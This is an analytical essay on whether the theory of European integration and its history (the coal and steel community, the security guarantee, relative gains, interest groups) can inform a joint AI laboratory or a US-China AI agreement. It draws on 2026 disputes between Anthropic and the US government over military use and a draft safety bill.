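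CERN gives little support to the hope of spillover, even if a copy has all six features. It has done its job very well for seventy years without gaining authority over anything beyond its own research, which makes it a nearly perfect case of what Schmitter called encapsulation. Airbus shows that countries can build a complicated product together, but the governments behind it gave it no public powers. These precedents support the claim that a joint AI laboratory is possible, but they don't suggest that it would grow into a regulator.

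### How outsiders might push the members together

Unlike CERN, an AI laboratory would make products that outsiders want or fear. This could matter because its members would have to decide how to respond.

In his 1969 paper on neofunctionalism, Schmitter called this process externalisation. He hypothesised that once members have adopted common policies, outsiders react to those policies and compel the members to take a common position towards them, whether or not the members had meant to. Members then come to rely more on their common institutions to work out that position. Trade policy fits this well. Once the six had agreed on a common external tariff, no member could lower it alone for the United States, so the European Commission negotiated for all of them in the trade talks that opened in Geneva in 1964.

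Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to license an AI partnership's joint model. Canada is willing, but Germany fears the model will leak. The members need a common rule on licences, someone to check the buyers, and probably a common answer when the US government asks who else has the model. Each of these would give the partnership's institution more to do.

Leicht expects outsiders to have the opposite effect. He thinks the United States would lure members away one at a time, for instance by offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, partly because they depend on American protection. Without those three, the EU, Canada and Australia would remain. Suppose, as an invented example, that each member has a 5% chance each year of accepting such an offer. The chance that all stay for four years is then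 about 54% with three members and 29% with six. One departure would probably also make others more likely.

The difference seems to be whether outsiders can bargain with members separately. The customs union prevented this for tariffs, but nothing did during the oil crisis, when most members joined the American-backed energy agency. An AI partnership would therefore need a rule against separate deals on chips and models before it could rely on outside pressure to unite it. Leicht suggests something close to this, a commitment of money and staff that members cannot take back if they leave. He would also have members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if Washington stopped selling them chips. That would be a fairly drastic common foreign policy, and members would need it at the start, well before externalisation had time to produce one.

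### Whether rivals would join

Supporters argue that a partnership need not divide the world further. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, which restates the *Blueprint*'s case, cites the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which American and other supercomputing centres jointly develop large models for science. Abecassis and colleagues think that members with advanced models of their own would have more say in global rules. They also think that a responsible laboratory would attract scarce researchers, which would push competitors to behave better.

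They also say that the partnership would strengthen its members' armed forces, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Brundage wants to merge projects because a single leader, far ahead of the rest, could slow down for safety. A successful laboratory in Europe or Canada would instead add another competitor near the front. Common rules inside the partnership also would not bind the American and Chinese companies that build the strongest systems, unless those countries joined or accepted similar rules.

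The European record on whether outsiders later join is mixed. Britain refused to join the six founding members of the European Economic Community, set up a rival free trade area with six other countries in 1960, and applied for membership the next year because it did not want to be shut out of a growing market. The Soviet Union never applied. Exclusion might well worry South Korea or Japan as it worried Britain. The United States and China have better models than the partnership could offer for some years, so they would lose little by staying out.

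Neofunctionalism cannot settle this question because it mainly explains how existing members deepen their union, not how new members join. The pressures it describes act on people already inside the union, but governments decide whether to admit new members. De Gaulle vetoed Britain's application in January 1963, when spillover was about as strong as it has ever been, and Britain did not join until 1973.

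Petropoulos and colleagues try to fill this gap with an admission procedure. An existing member would sponsor each applicant, and admission might require a supermajority both of all members and of the founders. The rule would make it easier to admit a country that everyone already trusts, such as South Korea, but it would also let a few founders keep China out indefinitely.

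## Whether integration needs an outside security guarantor

A security guarantor is an outside power that protects the members of a group and so lowers their fear of one another. In 1951, the United States protected the six countries that founded the European Coal and Steel Community, and it now protects most of the countries that might found a joint AI laboratory. Scholars disagree about whether Western Europe could have integrated without a guarantor. If it couldn't, an agreement that includes both the United States and China faces a problem that better institutional design will not fix, because no state is strong enough to protect either of them from the other.

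### Three explanations of the same decade

Realists give most of the credit to the United States. The best-known version of this argument is by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who calls the United States Europe's "pacifier" in *Why Is Europe Peaceful Today* (2010). In his account, the Soviet threat gave France, Britain and West Germany a reason to want one another strong. American troops in Germany also kept the Germans from attacking anyone, so their neighbours could let German industry recover with little fear that its steel would be used against them.

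Economic historians and many political scientists explain integration by commerce instead. Alan Milward argued that governments integrated to rescue the nation-state, because they needed export markets to pay for the jobs and welfare they had promised their voters. Andrew Moravcsik traced the main bargains to the interests of farmers and exporters, and gave geopolitics "a secondary role" (quoted in Hansen 2026, *EU Integration After the Liberal International Order*). A third group accepts Monnet's own explanation that France wanted to bind Germany.

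The three explanations are partly compatible. A Dutch minister who wanted to sell vegetables in the Ruhr had a commercial reason to sign the Treaty of Rome, and the presence of American troops may explain why he was not afraid of making Germany richer. Hansen combines the explanations in this way, arguing that economic interest drove integration and that American protection let governments put security aside while they pursued it. The main disagreement is over whether governments would have acted on the same interests if American troops had withdrawn.

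### American money, pressure and troops

The United States wanted Western Europe to integrate and made this one of the aims of the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe after the war. The Spectator (1949) reported that Paul Hoffman, who ran the American aid agency, had to show Congress enough progress towards a single European economy to justify another large grant. On 31 October 1949, Hoffman urged the recipient governments to form one large market (*Statement by Paul Hoffman at the 75th OEEC Council meeting*, CVCE).

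The governments replied by resolving to abolish import quotas on half of their private trade by 15 December. Time's *The Nations* pointed out that this left out the governments' own trade, which was large. Stafford Cripps said that Britain could not integrate its economy with the continent's in any way that would harm its other ties. A companion piece, Time's *Economics in the Anteroom*, judged that Europe's recovery had been spectacular but that integration had so far failed. The Spectator's *What Mr. Hoffman Wants* (1949) denied that Hoffman had delivered an ultimatum, since nobody could integrate Europe at short notice.

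American aid did not produce a common institution. The Library of Congress's *For European Recovery* somewhat overstates the aid agency's role in saying that it laid the foundation for the European Economic Community. Pressure on France achieved more. On 19 October 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told his ambassadors that France had to take the lead (*Telegram from Dean Acheson to the US Embassy in Paris*). Eleven days later he wrote to Schuman, proposing that France work out a common Allied policy to bring West Germany into Western Europe as soon as possible (*Letter from Dean Acheson to Robert Schuman*).

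Schuman announced his plan the following May, but Americans did not write it. Acheson (1950), in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*, reported that Monnet's group had apparently drafted it within the last few weeks and shown it to only a few French ministers. Acheson had been in Paris just before the announcement, and he was embarrassed that many people assumed he had been involved.

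Once the plan existed, Washington worked hard for it. The State Department's records for 1951 include a whole chapter titled *Efforts by the United States to assure the completion and ratification* of the plan. John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, did much of this work. He pressed the Germans to break up the Ruhr's coal sales cartel, which France had feared would dominate the new market. McCloy had powers over occupied Germany that no French diplomat had.

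The United States made its military guarantee when it signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, a year before Schuman's announcement, and in 1951 it decided to send four more divisions to Europe. This timing fits the realist account, but realists developed that account only after integration had succeeded. Ruggie and colleagues note that none of the leading realists of Haas's day expected European unification to succeed, although they could all see the American guarantee. George Kennan, who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, even opposed building NATO around a promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all.

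The American security guarantee was not sufficient for integration. Britain had it and stayed out of the Coal and Steel Community. Japan and South Korea have each had one since the 1950s and have built nothing similar together. Whether the guarantee was necessary is harder to say. No one can observe how Western Europe would have developed in the 1950s without American troops, so the case that it was necessary rests mostly on theory.

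### Relative gains

*Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco 1988) gave the standard version of the relative-gains theory, in reply to Keohane and other scholars who thought that institutions could overcome distrust. Grieco accepted that institutions can help catch cheats, but argued that even when everyone keeps an agreement, a government has to worry if its partner gains more and might later use the extra strength against it.

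Grieco put this into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines. In simpler notation:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value of the agreement to a state, V is what that state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between the two gains.

Suppose a joint project gives one state a gain (V) of 10 and its rival a gain (W) of 14, and k is the weight the first state puts on the gap between them. If k is 0.5, the project is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 to the first state, and it joins. If k is 3, the project is worth 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, and the state refuses, even though it would be 10 better off in absolute terms. The state joins only if k is below V/(W − V), which is 2.5 here.

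A guarantor lowers k. If an American army stands between France and Germany, an extra German gain of 4 annoys French steelmakers but poses little danger to France. According to a 2021 summary of his article, Grieco expected states with a shared defence to worry less about a gap with an ally than about the same gap with an antagonist. He also held that k never falls to zero, even between allies.

Negotiators can also narrow the gap. If the rival in the example hands over 0.3 of its gain, the first state gets 10.3 and the rival 13.7. With k at 3, the project is now worth 10.3 − 3 × 3.4 = 0.1 to the first state, just enough for it to join. The package deals that Haas admired could narrow the gap in this way, but only if both sides can measure what each will gain. That was easier for tonnes of steel than it would be for joint AI research.

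Lieshout found that Grieco's formula did not quite match his argument that a state refuses to join when its partner gains more. Under the formula, it refuses only when the gap is large or k is high. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, but the state still joins because the formula gives a value of 0.5. Lieshout also objected that the formula leaves out what happens if the state refuses. A state may hate seeing an ally gain far more than it does but still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. In the earlier example, a state that values the project at −2 should accept it if it values staying out at less than −2.

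Another criticism concerns k itself. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, draws on the political scientist Robert Powell, who held that governments care about relative gains when their surroundings are dangerous, for instance when attacking is easier than defending. He thought scholars had mistaken this effect for a cause. A high k therefore indicates that a state is fearful but doesn't explain why. Without an independent measure of danger, a scholar can also pick whichever k fits the outcome. The formula is still useful for asking which conditions would have to change before a rival could safely cooperate.

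### Why two is the hardest number

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but that this effect fades as more states compete.

A variation on the example, not taken from Duncan Snidal's model, shows why. Suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of all the others, with k still at 3. If only two states exist, a project that gives the first a gain of 10 and the second a gain of 14 is worth 10 − 3 × (14 − 10) = −2 to the first. If a third state exists but takes no part and gains nothing, the average gain of the other two falls to 7, and the project is worth 10 − 3 × (7 − 10) = 19. With six states, four of them outside the project, it is worth 31.6. The first state still falls behind its partner, but it pulls ahead of everyone else, and if it refuses, its partner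 may find another state to work with.

The six could benefit from this effect because France had several neighbours to think about. Nearly two hundred states could sign an AI treaty, but the United States and China each compare their AI systems mainly with the other's. If a state gives weight to only one rival, adding other members changes nothing and the project is worth −2 again.

Snidal's other, more hopeful result is that relative gains matter much less when the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. A moderate concern for relative gains might not prevent a deal if each government would prefer to stop a dangerous project as long as the other stopped too, but it probably would if each preferred to race whatever the other did.

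Supporters of cooperation often answer that governments deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating later. In Miller's version of the game, two players who cooperate for three rounds lose 3 each, while two who cheat throughout lose 15 each. But he points out that if one player can eliminate the other, there is no later round in which to punish cheating. Some people in both countries think a decisive lead in AI could give one side something like this power, and a record of cooperation would do little to reassure them.

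### The forecast for a Europe without American troops

The end of the Cold War offered a test. In 1990 Mearsheimer forecast that if the Soviet threat disappeared and American forces went home, Western European states would again distrust one another. They would worry about unequal gains and lost autonomy, and cooperation in the European Community would become harder. He thought Germany might want nuclear weapons, and that managing this would be better than resisting it.

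Stephen Van Evera, who disagreed with much of this, described him in *Primed for Peace* as a "qualified pessimist". His forecast depended on both the collapse of the Soviet Union and the departure of American troops. The Soviet Union collapsed, but American troops stayed, though in much smaller numbers. The European Union then created a common currency and admitted most of Eastern Europe.

Mearsheimer concluded in 2010 that Europe had stayed peaceful because the United States, its "pacifier", had stayed. This is consistent with what he wrote twenty years earlier, but it leaves untested his main prediction, about what would happen if the Americans left. The 1990s are evidence against the other half of his explanation, that the Soviet threat kept concern about relative gains in check. If that were right, integration should have slowed after 1991, but it sped up. By then, after forty years of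 common institutions, a common enemy was evidently not essential.

Fear of a reunified Germany helped produce the euro, which is hard for both sides to explain. A strong version of the guarantor theory would require American protection to have removed that fear, and it had not. Yet Germany's neighbours responded by integrating further, while Mearsheimer's theory suggests that such fear makes cooperation harder.

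In the German version of the 2010 lecture, *Warum herrscht Frieden in Europa*, Mearsheimer said that lasting peace would depend on whether serious trouble broke out between Russia and Ukraine and whether the United States stayed in Europe and kept NATO intact. Serious trouble did break out between Russia and Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. Mearsheimer returned to the American role in *Europe's Bleak Future*, a speech at the European Parliament in November 2025. He argues there that Washington has good reason to move forces from Europe to East Asia, because China, unlike Russia, could dominate its region. He treats NATO as the foundation of the European Union, so losing NATO would seriously undermine the Union.

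### Europe since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union has spent and borrowed jointly for defence on a scale it had never attempted before.

| Agreed | Measure | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, enlarged to 2024 | European Peace Facility | Ceiling raised from under €6 billion to over €17 billion | Refunds members for weapons sent to Ukraine, among other things |
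| 2023 | Ammunition production act (ASAP) | €500 million | Grants to expand factories |
| 2023 | Joint procurement fund (EDIRPA) | €300 million | Part of the cost when members buy weapons together |
| May 2025 | Security Action for Europe (SAFE) | Up to €150 billion | Loans to members for weapons, mostly bought jointly |
| 2025 | European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) | €1.5 billion | Grants to arms makers and joint projects |
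| December 2025 | Loan to Ukraine | €90 billion | Military and budget support for 2026 and 2027 |

European defence integration advanced mainly after American support came into doubt. From 2022 to 2024 the Russian threat was high but American support was firm, and new funds for arms production and joint buying came to less than €1 billion. In March 2025 Washington briefly suspended arms deliveries and intelligence to Ukraine. Two months later EU members agreed to SAFE, which is more than a hundred times as large as those funds combined. The war was already three years old, so doubt about the guarantor seems to explain the timing better than the threat alone. The two are hard to separate fully, because a Russian attack is more frightening if the Americans might not help.

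SAFE also moved a little authority to the EU level. The European Commission borrows the money on the markets, and no more than about 35% of the cost of a weapon's components may come from outside the EU and a few partner countries. Member states adopted SAFE under an emergency article of the EU treaty that requires only a qualified majority, so no single government could veto it. By contrast, Hungary used its veto to hold up more than €6 billion in European Peace Facility payments for Ukraine.

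Each member state that takes a SAFE loan from the EU has to repay it, buys weapons for its own forces and decides when to use them. The loans do not fund a European army like the one France rejected in 1954. This arrangement resembles the pattern that Genschel and Jachtenfuchs found earlier, in which common rules and finance support forces that remain national.

German rearmament is a more direct test of relative gains. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its limit on borrowing, and it can now outspend every neighbour. If k were high, Paris and Warsaw should have been alarmed. There was some unease, but most neighbours welcomed the change because they expected German tanks to face Russia. Their k seems to have stayed low even as confidence in the United States fell. Decades of common institutions may explain this, or the Russian threat may now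 keep k low, as the American guarantee used to. A better test of Mearsheimer's theory would be a Europe with neither the threat nor the guarantee, which has not yet been observed.

### Threat as a builder of institutions

The political scientists Daniel Kelemen and Kathleen McNamara make an argument that runs against the usual realist one. They start from the theory that war built the modern state, because rulers facing invasion needed armies, taxes to pay for them and officials to collect the taxes. According to Hansen, they argue that the European Union developed unevenly because markets mattered more than security in its development. It became a "legal colossus" with hardly any coercive power of its own. Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse, who compare regions around the world, also count security among the drivers of regionalism.

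On this view, American protection made it safe for European states to integrate coal, farming and money, but removed their main reason to integrate defence. If that protection weakens, they need common defence more but, by Mearsheimer's mechanism, find it harder to trust one another. The measures taken since 2022 so far support Kelemen and McNamara's account.

Hansen supports the argument by comparing three EU strategy documents. In 2003, officials stressed trade, investment and the spread of democracy. In 2016, they described the Union as "under threat" and called for strategic autonomy. By 2022, they were writing that other powers had turned economic interdependence into a weapon. These texts are better evidence of how officials justify integration than of what causes it, and officials in Brussels have an obvious interest in presenting each danger as a reason for more integration. The borrowing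 is stronger evidence, because members have to pay for it.

In the theory, though, states build common institutions to defend against a shared outside threat. A Russian attack, for example, would threaten both Poland and Germany. The United States and China have no such shared threat, and each is preparing for a threat from the other.

### What might replace a guarantor for the United States and China

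Proposals for AI agreements between the two powers rely on several substitutes for a guarantor. The formula helps show what each would change.

Mutual deterrence is the most familiar substitute for an outside guarantor. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons can survive being poorer or technically weaker than its rival, so deterrence should lower k, the country's sensitivity to relative gains. It does to some extent, but the Cold War superpowers still competed fiercely for influence, even in places of little value to them, and no common authority developed between them. Advanced AI might also weaken deterrence, for example by helping one side find the other's submarines. Fear of that would raise k in negotiations over AI itself.

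Some strategists want to extend deterrence to AI, with each side threatening to sabotage any project that might give the other a decisive lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, doubts that this would be enough. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that too many powerful actors believe they would win an AI race, and that people who expect unlimited wealth and power are hard to deter.

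Verification is the substitute for an outside guarantor that AI researchers have studied most, but it does not directly lower k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains. Inspectors can show that both sides are keeping an agreement, which makes the expected gains more certain. But if the agreement gives one side 10 and the other 14, the gap of 4 remains even when neither cheats. This was Grieco's original objection to institutions. Verification could help indirectly if it ruled out a secret breakthrough, because the gap would then be less dangerous.

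Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that checks on advanced AI require access to model weights, training processes and chip supplies, which both governments increasingly guard as military secrets. He accepts that verification has become more technically feasible, but says nobody has made it trustworthy enough for two governments so suspicious of each other. Earlier agreements on civilian technology mostly avoided this problem because they did not involve security secrets.

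A treaty could instead hold the gap constant. Leicht mentions the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a race in battleships when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. No outside power protected the signatories from one another. The treaty held the American, British and Japanese battle fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3, so each navy knew how large its fleet would be relative to the others. An equivalent treaty for AI would set a ratio of computing power. Abecassis and colleagues cite figures that put American computing power at about 4.7 times China's in October 2025. China is unlikely to accept that ratio permanently, and the United States is unlikely to give up its lead for a more equal one. The naval ratio lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would no longer accept the smaller share.

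The remaining candidate is a shared fear of AI that nobody controls. MIRI compares the agreement it wants with wartime coalitions of rivals. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and the Chinese Communists and Nationalists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Hitler invaded it. Such a fear works mainly through the term that Lieshout found missing from the formula. It makes refusal seem so dangerous that a state accepts a deal it would otherwise reject, even if k stays as high as before.

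In 1941, a shared enemy made Soviet gains partly British gains, because a stronger Red Army made Britain safer from Germany. Shared fear of AI would not usually have this effect. If the danger comes from very capable AI, a Chinese laboratory that becomes more capable increases the danger for Americans, and an American one does the same for the Chinese. Only gains in safety would help both countries, and the same research often improves both safety and capability.

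The two governments would also have to be afraid at the same time. MIRI imagines that one is fairly sure superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to pause. Leicht thinks governments disagree widely about how important AI is, and that each will change its mind several times during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. He expects leaders to agree only after a shock, in hurried meetings and on narrow subjects. But such a shock could also convince each government that it needs to get ahead of the other.

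MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat. Fighting between China's Communists and Nationalists resumed within a year of Japan's surrender. MIRI finds some encouragement in the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where the Allies planned the post-war financial system before winning the war. The Soviet Union sent delegates but never joined the institutions the conference created, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

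## Whether members must be few, similar and democratic

Besides American protection, the six states had advantages of their own: they were few, none dwarfed the rest, interest groups could freely press their governments, and their leaders had a good deal in common. An agreement on advanced AI does better on the number of members than people often assume, but badly on the other three points.

### How many have to agree

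Suppose every member of a common body has a veto, and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting a given proposal. The chance that six members all accept is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For 27 members, the present size of the EU, it is about 6%. Each of the 27 would have to be almost 98% likely to accept for the group to have the same chance as the six.

| Chance that each member accepts | Two members | Six members | 27 members |
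|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| 70% | 49% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 9% | 0.07% | practically nil |

Package deals also become harder as membership grows. Six members form 15 pairs and 27 form 351, and a mediator may have to settle a dispute between any pair.

This calculation underestimates how often friendly states agree. They often approve the same proposals because they face the same problem, and officials usually redraft a proposal that one government dislikes before anyone votes. The EU has also given up the veto on most ordinary laws, which pass if 15 of the 27 governments agree and represent at least 65% of the EU's population. If each government is 90% likely to agree, 15 votes are almost certain. But majority voting is a way of pooling sovereignty, and the United States and China are among the states least likely to let others outvote them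 on AI.

However, an AI agreement may need far fewer members than the EU's 27. According to figures Abecassis and colleagues cite for October 2025, the United States and China had about 94% of the computing power of the G7 and China combined. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, build most of the strongest models. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover most of what a limit on training has to cover. Adding Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bring in the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines.

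The harder problem is how much the United States and China, the two main parties, disagree. If each independently has a 30% chance of accepting a proposal, both accept 9% of the time, hardly more often than 27 friendly states would. Even 9% may be too high, because a limit that preserves the American lead appeals to Washington for the same reason that it repels Beijing. If each side likes a random half of all proposals, both like a quarter of them, but if each likes exactly the ones the other dislikes, there are none that both like. Snidal also found that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two states.

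The number of governments an agreement needs may not stay small. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) cites DeepSeek as evidence that developers can create, steal or copy the ingredients of advanced AI. If this is right, a deal between two governments would need more signatories every few years.

### When one member is too big

Suppose a common testing body proposes a rule, and each member would lose 4 by following it. A small member would lose 20 by leaving the body, because its companies need the body's certificate to sell abroad, so it accepts the rule. A dominant member would lose only 3 by leaving, because customers will buy its models anyway, so it refuses. The other members would suffer if it left, so the officials weaken the rule until the dominant member would lose less than 3 by following it.

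Officials in that position can do little of the brokering that Haas admired, because they can only look for what one government will tolerate. They also cannot easily compensate that government, because any fund they run would be small beside its economy. Hoffmann expected large states to be the hardest to bind, and one reason is that they can easily leave.

No voting rule solves the problem of one member holding most of the computing power. If votes in a body made up of the G7 and China followed computing power, the United States would have about 78% of them and could decide everything alone, so the other countries would have little reason to join. If each country had one vote, the other seven could overrule the United States with only 22% of the computing power, so the United States would reject that rule.

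The United States, which paid a quarter of the ILO's budget, left in 1977, complaining among other things that the organisation had become too political. The ILO's staff made heavy cuts before the United States returned in 1980. A large state can also remain a member and ignore a ruling. China has ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it refused to take part when the Philippines began an arbitration under the convention in 2013 about the South China Sea. When the tribunal issued its award in 2016, China declared it void.

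Börzel and Risse (2019), in *Grand Theories of Integration and the Challenges of Comparative Regionalism*, report a similar tendency in trade. Regional powers such as South Africa and Brazil often strike their own deals with rich countries instead of binding themselves to their neighbours. In North America, free trade area members trade heavily with one another but have delegated very little authority. Börzel and Risse attribute this to the United States' lack of interest in building a regional community, but the country's size would explain it about as well.

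De Gaulle's France had a reason to stay in the European Community because its farmers wanted money that only the Community would provide. An AI body would need to offer something that the United States and China wanted just as much. Bayer argues that international bodies can compel members only when they control a bottleneck. The International Monetary Fund does this with loans, and ICANN, which manages internet addresses, can cut off a domain name. She proposes creating a bottleneck for AI through a central register of the interfaces that other software uses to reach the most capable models. Companies would sign a contract with the common body to use the register, and those that broke its standards could lose access.

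Bayer would leave enforcement to the member states so that none loses its technological sovereignty. This makes the plan easier for states to sign but largely gives up control of the bottleneck because, unlike ICANN, the body would depend on the US government to cut off an American company.

### Who would play the part of the steelmakers

The interest groups that neofunctionalism relied on in the 1950s were steelmakers, unions and farmers. Many groups have a stake in AI, including hospitals, banks and workers who may lose their jobs, but few have organised across borders to ask for common limits. The companies that build advanced models are the most likely to do so, because they already sell abroad and would save money if every country accepted the same test.

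Bayer thinks these companies are so powerful that they should sit in the common body alongside governments. Because states now depend on the companies' infrastructure and data, she compares them to medieval lords, who held land and vassals and owed their king military service. She also thinks companies agree on standards more readily than hostile governments do, as engineers do in the IEEE, a standards association. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that companies take part in many AI forums, but argues that states still decide the agenda, the text and what happens afterwards.

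Two disputes in 2026 between Anthropic and its own government help to judge between these views. Neither involved an international body, but a company that cannot persuade its own government on security could hardly push it towards a common authority.

### What Anthropic could and could not change

The first dispute was over a contract that let the American military use Anthropic's Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded on 24 February that the company accept "all lawful uses" by the 27th. It refused on the 26th. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), a guide for contractors, reports that President Trump ordered every federal agency the next day to stop using the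 company's technology. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut Claude out of the military's systems and out of contractors' work for the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts over its designation as a supply chain risk. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against control of vital technology during a war (MeriTalk). In August a judge in California called a parallel designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the Washington court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. The majority said the president and his secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals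 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The opening pages of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) list fifteen outside briefs supporting the company and one supporting the government. The company's supporters included trade associations, civil liberties groups, a former defence secretary, 149 former judges, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Pluralist theory would expect such a coalition to have influence, but it did not change the outcome in that court.

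The courts protected some things that matter to Haas's mechanism. Anthropic kept its terms, stayed in business and won once in court. The Washington judges found that the government had acted because of the contract, not because the company had campaigned for regulation, so they did not endorse punishing a firm for lobbying. An American AI company can therefore refuse its government and argue with it in public, though with some harm to itself, but it has much less power to decide how the government uses AI in war.

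The second dispute was about a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the bill the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger. The danger would have to involve over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the models, but they would need no licence and the developer could pay them.

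Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complains that under Anthropic's draft the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it. He reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after the executive had targeted it.

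If Hashim is right, the first dispute helps explain the second, because a company that wants a judge between itself and the Commerce Department is unlikely to ask for an international inspector with more discretion. Amodei has since taken a stronger position. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he conceded in December that the draft had overridden too many state laws, and said that Anthropic would support mandatory tests, employee-level access for evaluators, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unenthusiastic response outside the company.

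Firms may find it easier to stop a law than to get one passed. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that three senators had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a new product did shift the White House. Officials had dismissed AI's security risks for months, but changed their tone after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

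A stricter law at home could still push American firms towards an international agreement, since a company that has to wait before training its next model will want its Chinese rivals to wait too. Haas would have expected this pressure. But the company can instead ask Washington to cut off its rivals' supply of chips, and Amodei has argued for strict export controls for years. Under the 1951 treaty, French steelmakers could not ask Paris to cut off coal to German mills.

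### Interest groups under party rule

China's AI companies are mostly private, compete hard and want foreign customers, so they share many commercial interests with companies in democracies, but they have fewer ways to act on those interests. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the party controls the only legal trade union federation. Börzel and Risse note that groups in authoritarian countries with state-controlled economies are unlikely to mobilise for common institutions.

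In China, companies and scholars do influence rules on ordinary products. In April 2023 the country's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After companies and scholars commented, the final version in July required developers only to take effective measures to improve the data, and exempted systems the public could not use.

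Chinese companies take a risk when they oppose the government openly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had halted the stock market debut of his finance company, Ant, which was to raise over $34 billion. The government also puts security before companies' commercial interests. In 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, although the companies wanted it. A Chinese developer could not respond by suing, as Anthropic did, because China's law on suing the government excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

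Chinese experts have more room to act than companies do, mainly as advisers. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, has joined Western colleagues in signing warnings about extreme risks from AI, and party leaders invite scientists to lecture them on the subject. But experts who advise the leadership cannot organise voters or firms against it, and they need its permission to meet foreigners. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

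Ruggie and colleagues summarise Haas as saying that political systems without pluralism may have "functional equivalents" of Western interest groups. In China these might be ministries and provinces, which constantly bargain with one another over policy. A ministry that wanted to export AI services might argue for common tests, much as a steel association would. But the ministry answers to the same leadership as the army, and that leadership can end the argument by calling the subject a matter of security.

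All this is a bigger problem for Haas's mechanism than for cooperation. If the Chinese leadership wanted an agreement on AI, it could sign one with less trouble at home than an American president would have. But companies and experts could do little to push the leadership further than it already wanted to go, so any spillover on the Chinese side would have to start with the leaders themselves.

### Whether a sense of community has to come first

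Haas expected loyalty to follow institutions. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks developed a rival view, post-functionalism, which reverses that order. As Börzel and Risse put it, members can make lasting arrangements to pool and delegate authority only if they already have some sense of community.

*A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) holds that efficiency, distribution and identity separately shape people's views on who should decide. A common AI safety test, for instance, would be efficient if it replaced fifty national ones. It would affect distribution if it suited American models better than French ones. Identity matters when voters ask why foreigners should decide which models their hospitals may use, and showing that the test saves money does not answer their question.

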